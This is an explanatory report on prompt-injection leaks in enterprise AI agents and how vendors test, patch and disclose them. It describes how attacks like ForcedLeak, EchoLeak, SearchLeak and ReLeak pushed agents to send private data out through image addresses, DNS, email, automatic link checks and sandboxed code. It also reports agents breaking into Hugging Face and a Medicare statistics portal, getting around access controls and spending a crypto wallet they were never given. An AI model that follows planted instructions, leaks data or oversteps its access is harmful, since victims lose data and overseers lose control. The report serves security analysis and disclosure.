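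In November 2025 Anthropic opened its browser extension to everyone on its Max plan. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, against software that could make 100 attempts in each test environment. The company said this rate still carried meaningful risk.

In 2026 Anthropic made its Claude in Chrome extension generally available on all its paid plans. By then its newer models had stopped every attack in the original test, even without extra safeguards, so the company retired that test. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* instead reports tests that used stronger attacks written by professional testers.

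| Stage | Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 pilot | 123 test cases | No special safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025 pilot | 123 test cases | New safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 beta | Automated attacker, 100 attempts | Opus 4.5, new safeguards | About 1% |
| 2026 general availability | Professional attacks | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
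| 2026 general availability | Professional attacks | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| 2026 general availability | Professional attacks | Opus 5, current safeguards | 0% |

In the November test, 1% of attacks on the extension succeeded when it ran Opus 4.5. Anthropic later tried better attacks on the same model, with the strongest safeguards it had in November, and about one in six succeeded. Anthropic also changed some model settings and how it judged success, so the better attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a customer who read "1%" in November would have been far too confident in the product. The 0% result for Opus 5 may prove just as optimistic once people write better attacks, and 0.3% of attacks already succeeded against Claude Fable 5, another current model.

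Anthropic used these results to justify giving the agent more freedom. In the finished version, a separate program compares actions with the user's request, and Claude then approves those it judges safe. It no longer asks the user about each one, though users can turn off this automatic approval. More testing therefore led to better safeguards but also to less human approval by default.

The long preview didn't reveal every flaw. Manifold published the fake-click flaw in July 2026, almost 11 months after the pilot began. Ordinary users are unlikely to find such a flaw because nothing goes wrong until someone attacks them. A preview is useful for finding awkward requests, broken websites and common mistakes, but people paid to attack the product are needed to find flaws that only show up in an attack.

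A preview also puts real people at risk. The 1,000 volunteers accepted that risk, but the friends and colleagues whose emails were in their inboxes didn't. In a preview of an enterprise agent, the people who hadn't agreed would include the customer's own customers. A vendor can reduce this risk by starting with invented data or read-only tools.

Anthropic's schedule is some evidence that competition doesn't always shorten testing. In August 2025 it said the arrival of other browser agents made its safety work "especially urgent", but it kept its own extension in limited release for months. Perplexity's competing browser agent, Comet, was already public in 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, and security researchers discovered several ways to inject instructions into it that year. Perplexity may have tested Comet without publishing the results, but its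 customers had much less information about safety than Anthropic's did.

The preview may also have eased the pressure on Anthropic to finish the extension, as Microsoft's preview of autonomous agents may have done for Microsoft. By November, everyone on Anthropic's Max plan could use the extension, so delaying general availability hurt the company less than keeping the product private would have.

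### How long testers get

The most direct evidence that competition shortened testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

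This evidence is stronger than a cluster of launch dates because it comes from people who saw the work and named the cause, but it is still a newspaper's account of what unnamed people believed. OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, since software can run thousands of attacks overnight. But automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. People need time to think of new attacks, and the results for Opus 4.5 show how much new attacks can change the findings.

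The report was about models, so it doesn't establish that Salesforce, Microsoft or ServiceNow cut their tests of agent platforms. What it describes could still affect those platforms indirectly. A vendor that wants to offer a new model on its release day has to finish its own tests of the assembled agent by then, and may have had the final version of the model for only a short time.

In August 2026, OpenAI described a different approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, saying that new safeguards were guiding how fast it developed models. It cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. In September, the company's *Path to Astra* said that further evaluations had confirmed this and that the model needed stronger safeguards.

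Astra shows that OpenAI will add testing when it sees a severe danger, in that case what the model could do to other people's computers, even when it faces strong competitors. A sales agent that emails a customer list to a stranger is a much smaller problem and wouldn't trigger the same checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out precautions for research, internal use and public release. A company that builds an agent on an OpenAI model still has to test its own tools and permissions.

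## Why patched data leaks keep coming back

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers reported named data leaks in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot products, including the eight in the table below. In every case, an outsider could use a form, an email or a link to make the software send out private data. Salesforce and Microsoft fixed the flaws, but within months researchers got data out again, often through the same entry point.

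Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several products. Copilot Studio is its platform for agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions, and Copilot Personal is a consumer assistant. The two assistants mostly act when asked, so they work less independently than an enterprise agent. But they also combine text from outsiders with private data, so they can leak data in the same way.

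### How long the fixes took

The table gives a range where the report date is known only to the month or to within a few weeks. Dashes mark missing details.

| Leak and date published | Entry point | Data within reach | Way out | Fix | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce (September 2025) | Lead form | Customer records | Image address on an expired domain | 8 September 2025: agents' output limited to trusted addresses | 42 |
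| PipeLeak, Agentforce (April 2026) | Lead form | Customer records | Email | By April 2026 | — |
| SalesBleed, Agentforce (September 2026) | Lead form | Customer records | Domain name lookup | 18 August 2026: gap in the address filter closed | 49–78 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | Email | Anything in Copilot's context | Image fetched through Teams | By 11 June 2025 | 161 at most |
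| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio (April 2026) | SharePoint form | Customer data in SharePoint | Email | 15 January 2026 | 52 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2026) | Link | Email, OneDrive and SharePoint | Request made by Bing | Early June 2026 | — |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal (August 2026) | Link | Connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar | — | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 |
| ReLeak, images (December 2026) | Email | Email and files the user can open | Image fetched by Bing | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 |
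| ReLeak, generated files | Email | As above | Link in a saved document | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | As above | Code run by Copilot | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 |

The security company Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the ReLeak dates. Microsoft made the ReLeak fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and caused none of the delay.

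Microsoft fixed the code flaw in ReLeak weeks before the other two, perhaps because it had rated that flaw critical. CoSnitch took the longest to fix. The United Nations University dates the report to December 2025, about eight months before the patch. Microsoft may have given it a lower priority because only the consumer product had the flaw, according to the security news site Breached.company. Reprompt, an earlier leak in the same product, took about five months to fix, from August 2025 to January 2026, according to The Next Web.

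ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher in a week by removing a sample agent, and OpenAI fixed its agent builder in four days by removing a link feature. Removing a feature is usually quicker than making it safe, but it only works if customers can do without the feature, so Microsoft could hardly stop Copilot from reading email.

### Demonstrations and attacks

ReLeak was a demonstration by researchers at Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, who published it on 3 December 2026, after Microsoft had fixed all three flaws. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) makes it sound like a crime in progress by calling it a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link.

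*Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) reports that Cato said it knew of no affected customers. Faisal's article attributes the same statement to Cato in its text but to Microsoft in its subheading. Who made the statement matters because Microsoft runs Copilot and may have logs that would reveal an attack, while Cato can't see what happened inside other companies' accounts.

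Other descriptions of these leaks are confusing too. The title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) suggests that Microsoft's and Salesforce's customers lost data in April, but the entry describes flaws that a security company discovered. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the leak of that name a "real-world" exploit, meaning it worked on a product already in use, but Aim Labs (2025), the team that found it, knew of no affected customers. Breached.company likewise reports no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch in an attack.

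These statements are only mildly reassuring, because an employee whose assistant leaks a file while answering an ordinary question may not notice, so victims might never report it. But criminals often have easier methods than prompt injection. The thieves who copied Salesforce data through the Drift chat agent in 2025 used stolen tokens instead.

The researchers also have a commercial interest, since all eight leaks in the table were reported by companies that sell security products: Noma, Capsule Security, Zenity, Varonis, and Aim Security, which Cato bought in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents Cato's findings on a website that also advertises "AI Security for Agents". Varonis' *ForcedLeak and the Future of AI Agent Security* (2025) calls ForcedLeak "operational, scalable, and actively exploitable", though it was last updated seven weeks after Salesforce's fix.

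A commercial motive can explain a dramatic name or an exaggerated warning, but the flaws themselves were real, because Microsoft and Salesforce patched them. The motive probably has more influence on which products get tested. A leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot attracts far more attention than one in a little-known agent platform, so researchers look hardest at popular products. A platform without any named leaks may be safer, or researchers may not have tested it.

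Researchers also return to products they have broken before. The team that found EchoLeak later found ReLeak, and Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. The two series are therefore good evidence that these products could still leak after a patch, but they can't show that Microsoft's or Salesforce's products leak more than their rivals'.

### Three leaks from the same lead form

In ForcedLeak, a stranger typed instructions into the description box of a Web-to-Lead form, the kind the refrigeration company uses for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent also followed those instructions, collecting customer data and putting it into the address of an image on an outside server.

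Salesforce already had a safeguard against this. Willison's *ForcedLeak* describes a content security policy, a rule that limits which sites a browser may load a page's content from. The rule worked as written, but one site on the approved list had an expired domain that anyone could buy. Salesforce corrected the list, then made agents check their output against its Trusted URLs, a list of web addresses that customers approve. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that the patches stopped agents sending output to untrusted addresses.

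After this fix, the agent still read the description box and had the same access to customer records. Capsule's PipeLeak exploited both in April 2026. It also started with a lead form, but sent the data through the agent's permitted email tool, which a list of approved web addresses doesn't restrict.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both PipeLeak and ShareLeak, Capsule's similar attack on Copilot Studio. In ShareLeak, the attacker filled in a SharePoint form instead of a lead form. According to Claw Times, the US government's vulnerability database classes ShareLeak as a low-complexity attack that requires no privileges. A vendor can't simply block email as it can images, because companies often want their agents to send email.

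Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, nine months after the ForcedLeak fix. The attack got past Trusted URLs itself by sending data through the domain name system. Poireault reports that Salesforce fixed the problem by repairing the filter that removes untrusted addresses from an agent's output. Like the ForcedLeak fix, this repair closed a route by which data could leave. Zenity's researchers warned that the same kind of attack could work on other vendors' agents.

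Blocking the route that data leaks through also leaves the attacker's text in place. After ForcedLeak, Infosecurity Magazine advised companies to search their existing sales leads for suspicious instructions. A lead submitted in summer 2025 can stay in a database for years, and an agent may still read it. The old instructions might no longer work, because they name a route that Salesforce has closed, but a company that doesn't look for them can't know what else they contain.

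### How Copilot's new abilities became ways out

To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an employee an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's documents and messages for relevant text and adds it to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the attacker's email matched a question the employee later asked, it went into the prompt alongside confidential material.

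The attack had to get past several Microsoft safeguards, including a classifier (a program trained to recognise prompt injection), a filter that removed suspicious links from answers, and a content security policy that limited where images could come from. Reddy and Gujral explain how it passed each one. The email avoided the classifier, and the answer used a less common link format that the filter missed. The browser then requested an image through a Microsoft Teams service on the policy's approved list, and the service fetched it from the attacker's server.

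Aim Labs said that, as far as it knew, customers could not have prevented the attack through administrator settings or user behaviour. That is a problem for the shared responsibility model, and it means buyers depended entirely on Microsoft's fix, which took up to five months.

SearchLeak used a similar detour a year later. The attacker's instructions arrived in a link, so the employee had to click once. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that the data within reach included emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. TechRadar lists three flaws that the attack combined: prompt injection, a timing error in how the page displayed its content, and server-side request forgery, which let an outsider make Bing, Microsoft's search engine, send a request. This last flaw is dangerous because other software trusts requests to or from the server.

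The extra guardrails on Microsoft's enterprise search didn't stop SearchLeak. Varonis had already shown the same one-click approach in Reprompt, which it reported to Microsoft in August 2025, many months before Microsoft fixed SearchLeak.

In ReLeak, an email could again make Copilot put private data into an image address, and Bing again fetched the image. Tamilselvan explains that Microsoft's browser rule covered the image but not the further request that Microsoft's own service then made. EchoLeak had exposed the same gap with Teams. Preventing these leaks required checking both which services were on the approved list and what each of them would fetch.

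The two other parts of ReLeak used abilities beyond answering questions. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and an injected instruction could make it save a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. One to eight minutes after the conversation ended, something in Microsoft's systems opened the link, even though the employee hadn't opened the file. Cato's researchers thought the requests looked like an automatic link check. If they were right, a feature meant to protect users from bad links delivered the data to the attacker.

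Copilot can also write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft says this code runs in isolated virtual machines (computers simulated in software) with no network traffic in or out. But Cato got code to send data directly to an outside server. The network itself should have blocked this traffic, but the block depended partly on settings that the code could change. Google's Dialogflow had a similar weakness because customers' code could change a file that controlled how it ran.

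CoSnitch shows how an attack can outlast the conversation it started in. Copilot Personal has a memory that carries information between sessions, and UNU reports that hidden text on a web page could write new instructions into that memory when a user asked for a summary. The instructions remained after a change of password or device, and the only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset the memory by hand. Users may therefore still need to remove old instructions after a patch blocks new ones.

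### Why it is hard to close every way out

An agent that can't send data out can't leak it, so blocking the routes out works in principle. But vendors have to find every route, and they keep adding new ones.

Suppose an agent has ten routes for sending data out, and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 routes it is about 64%. Real flaws aren't independent, because a team that overlooks one kind of request will probably overlook it elsewhere, but the risk still grows with each feature that adds a route. A vendor that fixes one route and ships two more may end up with a product that is more likely to leak data than before.

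Isolation is safer than closing routes one by one, if the network enforces it. It would have stopped Copilot's code from contacting an outside server, but it wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, where the bad address was on the approved list, or PipeLeak, where email was an approved tool. To prevent those leaks, a vendor also has to restrict what data may leave by an approved route.

Removing the untrusted input would stop all eight leaks, but it would make the products much less useful to customers. The refrigeration company could replace its free-text box with menus for the type of shop, the product and the quantity. Nobody can hide an instruction in a menu choice, provided the server rejects anything that isn't on the menu. But a supermarket with an unusual request would have to phone. Menus wouldn't work for an email assistant, because people expect it to read whatever arrives.

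Least privilege limits the damage without stopping the injection. Narrower file permissions help with Copilot, but Tamilselvan points out that an employee's right to read a document doesn't include permission to send it outside the company. The software needs a separate rule for that, because otherwise an attacker might obtain any document the employee is allowed to read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for a leak into a practical rule. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session: read untrusted input, use sensitive data or systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. The last category is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes records. Under this rule, the refrigeration company's sales agent would need approval for its emails.

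### Designs that separate instructions from data

Some researchers have tried to keep all three abilities and control how data moves between them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL, which uses two language models and a layer of ordinary software.

Suppose an employee asks the refrigeration company's agent to reply to a new enquiry with a price. One model receives only the employee's request and turns it into a short program: read the enquiry, find the product's name, look up its price, and email it to the person who sent the enquiry. A second model, which has no tools, reads the enquiry and returns the product's name. Ordinary software runs the program and records where every piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks whether the company's rules allow that data to go to that address.

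A stranger who writes "list your largest customers" in the form can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the form. The stranger might still cause the agent to use the wrong product name and so give the wrong price. CaMeL doesn't prevent that kind of error, or a misleading summary that triggers no forbidden action.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents doing office, banking and travel jobs, while an unprotected system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where, and a small company may not know how.

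The loss could be greater for the agents that vendors most want to sell. An employee who says "answer this with a price" has given the agent a plan, but one who says "deal with this email" wants the agent to take its plan from the email. If it does, the sender is instructing the agent. A cautious system has to refuse, ask the employee or choose from a fixed list of permitted jobs. A list is probably good enough for common requests such as returns and price enquiries.

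In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed a related design that gives data two labels, one for trustworthiness and one for confidentiality. Ordinary code then blocks actions that would break a rule about those labels. For example, a rule could forbid an agent that has read an outsider's email from sending confidential data to an outside address. The researchers found that agents using this design could complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with guaranteed protection.

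They published it in May 2025, the month before EchoLeak became public, so Microsoft had people who understood the problem and had a promising answer to part of it. But the company may not have been able to add that answer to Copilot that summer. A product used by many companies would need reliable labels for years of existing emails and files, including documents that mix employees' text with text copied from outsiders. Each company would also have to agree on the rules.

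### Quick patches or an unsolved problem

One explanation for the repeated leaks is that vendors chose quick patches so they could keep shipping features. The fixes whose details are known fit this explanation well, since they closed a route for leaking data but left the agent reading the same text with the same access. Cato's researchers complained after ReLeak that "too little progress has been made". In the release-time model, a vendor that can fix flaws cheaply after launch has less reason to find them beforehand. Patches on the vendor's own servers can be cheap to distribute.

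But a narrow patch is also the right first response to a leak. If a redesign takes a year, customers are better off with the known route closed in six weeks. The patch becomes a problem only if the redesign never follows, and outsiders can't easily see whether one is under way. Some of the patches were also slow. A vendor eager to return to new features would be unlikely to spend eight months on a patch, though it might leave the repair waiting while its engineers worked on something else.

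The other explanation is that nobody has a general solution to prompt injection. OpenAI has said the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to HackingPassion, a security blog. Microsoft's record supports this. Its classifier didn't stop EchoLeak in 2025 or any of the three parts of ReLeak in 2026, although the company had more than a year to improve it. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products. The head of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. The problem would probably be less widespread if one vendor's haste were the only cause, but an industry-wide rush could produce the same pattern.

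The lack of a general solution explains why agents kept following strangers' instructions. It does much less to explain how data got out, because many of the routes were ordinary software faults. Engineers knew how to check an approved list for expired domains and block a sandbox from reaching the internet long before anyone sold an AI agent.

The image route wasn't new either. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a Bing agent could leak data through an image, 16 months before Agentforce went on sale and two years before EchoLeak became public. Salesforce and Microsoft evidently knew about the danger, because both had rules restricting images, but they hadn't tested those rules thoroughly. A company might cut that kind of testing short to meet a launch date.

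A rushed launch can't explain everything that happened afterwards, though. Agentforce had been on sale for almost 20 months when Zenity reported SalesBleed, so a company that had postponed a redesign to meet its first deadline would have had time to return to it. If competition was still responsible, it was probably because the company was still racing to add features, or was reluctant to sell an agent that completes fewer tasks than a rival's. In a demonstration, a buyer would easily notice CaMeL's seven-point drop in task completion but wouldn't see the leak it prevents.

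None of these disclosures includes evidence that would show whether competition over release dates caused the leaks to return, such as a plan for a safer design that managers dropped because a competitor was about to launch. Bing is the clearest case of an avoidable repeat. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026, and by 20 August Cato had reported that Bing could again carry data out of Copilot. Microsoft didn't need new research on prompt injection to check every service that fetches outside addresses for Copilot. Outsiders can't tell whether it skipped that check or did it and missed the Bing route.

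## How flaws and incidents are made public

Most of what customers know about the leaks in Agentforce and Copilot comes from the researchers who found them. Those leaks were vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that someone could use to do harm. In an incident, harm has already occurred, as when thieves copied Salesforce data through the Drift chat agent in 2025. A company with a vulnerable agent needs a fix, and after an incident it also needs to find out what it lost and whom to warn.

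Publishing a vulnerability is useful to customers even after the vendor has fixed it, because someone may have exploited it earlier without being noticed. The refrigeration company could search its logs and old sales enquiries for signs of such an incident, but only if it knows there was a flaw and roughly how it worked.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure developed around software that customers install on their own computers. A researcher reports a flaw privately, and the vendor confirms it, judges how serious it is and writes a patch. Both keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready so that attackers don't learn of it earlier. The vendor then releases the patch with a public advisory, usually including a CVE identifier, and the researcher publishes the details. Customers use the CVE to check whether they run an affected version.

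OpenAI aims to acknowledge a researcher's report within three business days (OpenAI, 2025). It asks the researcher not to share details until it has a fix, and then works out a publication date with them. It may reserve a CVE number early, but the number stays private until publication.

A vendor of installed software usually has to announce a patch, because customers who don't hear about it may not install it. A cloud vendor can fix its own servers and protect every customer without telling anyone there was a problem. An outside researcher who found the flaw can still publish it alone, but if the vendor's own staff found it, nobody outside the company may know about it.

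Silent fixes also make an early launch more attractive. A vendor that tells nobody about a flaw mostly avoids having to answer worried customers and losing some of their trust. This makes fixing flaws after launch less of a burden, so the vendor ships more of them.

### Who decides whether a cloud flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program authorises many vendors, including Microsoft, ServiceNow and OpenAI, to issue CVE identifiers for flaws in their own products. The company whose product has the flaw therefore often decides whether the flaw gets an identifier.

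For years the rules discouraged assigning CVEs to flaws in cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a rule added in 2019 allowed a CVE if customers or other outside parties had to act to resolve the flaw. Tenable complained that cloud customers were "entirely beholden" to providers for fixes, according to TechTarget. Tenable also said that Microsoft had reclassified one of Tenable's findings from a security issue to a "best practice recommendation" days before publication.

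In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) introduced CVEs for cloud services. According to TechBriefly (2025), the company promised to issue them for critical flaws whether or not customers needed to act. Under the CVE Program's newer rules, an issuer should assign a CVE if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. But issuers keep some discretion, and the program's *CNA Operational Rules* describe the system as voluntary.

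OpenAI's policy is closer to the old approach. The company generally doesn't reserve CVEs for problems on its own servers. It assigns them only to flaws that outsiders report, and it excludes jailbreaks and other model misbehaviour, which it asks people to report separately. A flaw like the one in its agent builder, which OpenAI fixed on its own servers, would therefore not normally get a CVE.

A CVE can be useful to customers even after the vendor has fixed the flaw. In May 2026, Microsoft published one for an Azure DevOps flaw with the maximum score of 10 and told customers they needed to do nothing. Security Point Break (2026) points out that customers can still audit their logs and review their settings, though they have to trust the vendor's fix.

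### What vendors published about five flaws

| Flaw | Fix | What the vendor published | Vendor's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-log gap, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Due 17 August 2025 | No CVE or customer notice | Customers had nothing to install; the flaw was "important", not "critical" |
| BodySnatcher, ServiceNow | 30 October 2025 | CVE on 12 January 2026 | None for the 74-day gap |
| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio | 15 January 2026 | CVE on 22 January 2026 | General promise of CVEs for critical cloud flaws |
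| PipeLeak, Agentforce | By April 2026 | Reportedly no CVE or advisory | None |
| Calendar attack, Claude Desktop Extensions | Anthropic declined in February 2026 | Statements to the finder and the press | Users install the tools and grant the permissions |

Capsule found both ShareLeak and PipeLeak, which each used a form to make an agent email out customer data. Microsoft issued a CVE for ShareLeak. Capsule said Salesforce had neither issued a CVE nor published an advisory for PipeLeak. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default when agents send email. The new default probably protects customers more than a CVE would. But Salesforce's statement, as quoted there, doesn't explain the missing CVE, and someone comparing the two platforms by their CVEs would wrongly conclude that only Microsoft's had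 leaked.

Microsoft's CVE record, the CVE Program's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), also contained little detail. It describes the flaw in one sentence, as a way for an outsider to view sensitive information over a network, and doesn't mention forms or prompt injection. A customer who read it in January wouldn't have known to search SharePoint forms for planted instructions, and Capsule didn't publish the details until April.

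ServiceNow took longer to publish, but its delay was easier to justify. According to the CVE Program's record (2026), ServiceNow reserved the CVE number for BodySnatcher on 28 October 2025. The Hacker News reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts two days later. But some customers run the software themselves and had to install the update, so publishing immediately would have alerted attackers to a flaw those customers might not have fixed. ServiceNow hasn't said whether this was why it waited. The delay had a downside for hosted customers, who were already safe from new attacks but, unless ServiceNow told them privately, didn't know to look for earlier ones.

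The flaw in Copilot's audit log is the clearest case of a silent fix leaving customers with a problem. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened the file. A user could cause this deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual trace. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the gap was in records of files stored in SharePoint Online.

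Korman reported the flaw that day. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes Microsoft's response. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's case tracker still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. When he asked about a CVE, Microsoft replied that it issued them only when customers had to act. Korman pointed out that this contradicted the company's published policy, and Microsoft then said the flaw wasn't severe enough. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

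The second reason does fit Microsoft's policy, as Korman accepts. But customers had a risk to assess even though they had nothing to install. The fix corrected future records but left gaps in the old ones, and a company might rely on those old records in a lawsuit or an investigation. Because Korman came across the problem by accident, many companies' logs were probably incomplete without anyone trying to hide anything.

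Anthropic's case is different because Claude Desktop Extensions run on the user's own computer. They add tools to Claude's desktop app, such as one that reads a calendar and another that runs code. The security company LayerX put instructions in a calendar event and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude followed the instructions and ran the code. The extensions had the user's full privileges and no sandbox, so an attacker who sent such an event could have taken over the computer.

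Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It later told reporters that the flaw could affect only users who had deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. People take similar risks whenever they install third-party software, but a user who lets one tool read a calendar and another run code may not realise that a stranger's meeting invitation can connect the two.

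When Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, users could at least judge its reasons and remove the extensions. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, but LayerX assigned that score itself. ServiceNow rated BodySnatcher at 9.3. A finder may benefit from a high score and a vendor from a low one, so users can't reliably tell from these scores which flaw was worse.

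### What OpenAI disclosed about its own agents

Companies have less practice at publishing incidents that their own agents cause. OpenAI was still working out its approach publicly in July 2026, when it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic later reported similar incidents involving its own agents. Both companies then admitted that their agents had done more than first disclosed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

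OpenAI didn't disclose another incident until outsiders found it. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that its agents had reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language coding site, starting in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known about the incident for weeks but kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was similar to others the company had already shared, and that it was time to set standards for when to report such incidents.

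OpenAI published those standards on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model ignored its instructions or did something its developer hadn't authorised and wouldn't have wanted. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

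By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, and OpenAI didn't find out until September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of three of the newest four cases months after they happened.

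The cases were therefore published late partly because they were discovered late. An automated grader reviewing the hospital-data task had marked some of the agent's answers correct. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs. The latest of the 19 cases happened on 6 October and was public within about ten days, so better monitoring may already be shortening the delay before publication.

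Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia about four weeks later, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from emails tabled in parliament.

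The email came 83 days after the breach. Discovering the breach took up to 54 of those days, and telling the agency took at least 29. The email went to a public address for security tips, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. It reported a "security vulnerability", which the agency spent several days confirming. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. It might have heard sooner if the email had begun by saying that OpenAI's agent had already broken in.

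None of this involved a product that companies could buy. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody has shown that a competitor's launch delayed the email. The case is still relevant to enterprise agents because a platform vendor also has to notice what an agent did among a huge number of runs and then reach the right person at the organisation it harmed.

### Why incident databases can mislead

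A buyer might check a public database to learn which agents have caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could occur. AI writes the summaries and the reasons for each classification.

The OECD monitor classed Capsule's demonstrations of ShareLeak and PipeLeak as an incident because, according to its entry, the vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)". Capsule had exploited them in tests to show that the attacks work, but the system seems to have treated those tests as proof that criminals had carried out the attacks.

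OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026) also classes the Claude extensions flaw as an incident, citing "realized harm potential", a phrase that conflates incidents with hazards. Yet OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classes much the same kind of weakness as a hazard, because nobody had reported specific harm.

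Counting entries can also mislead, because separate entries may cover some of the same events. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) overlap in this way and are three days apart. The first says the breach at Modal, a cloud computing company, affected only a customer's account, while the second lists Modal itself among the victims.

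The separate AI Incident Database filed the Copilot audit-log flaw as Incident 1218. Calling it an incident is easier to defend because Korman's own log was already wrong before he tried to make it wrong, although nobody knows of an employee who used the flaw to hide their activity.

Databases also depend on what companies choose to publish. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR had an AI agent search public documents for agent misbehaviour and kept 24 incidents with enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that agents from companies that published nothing never misbehave.

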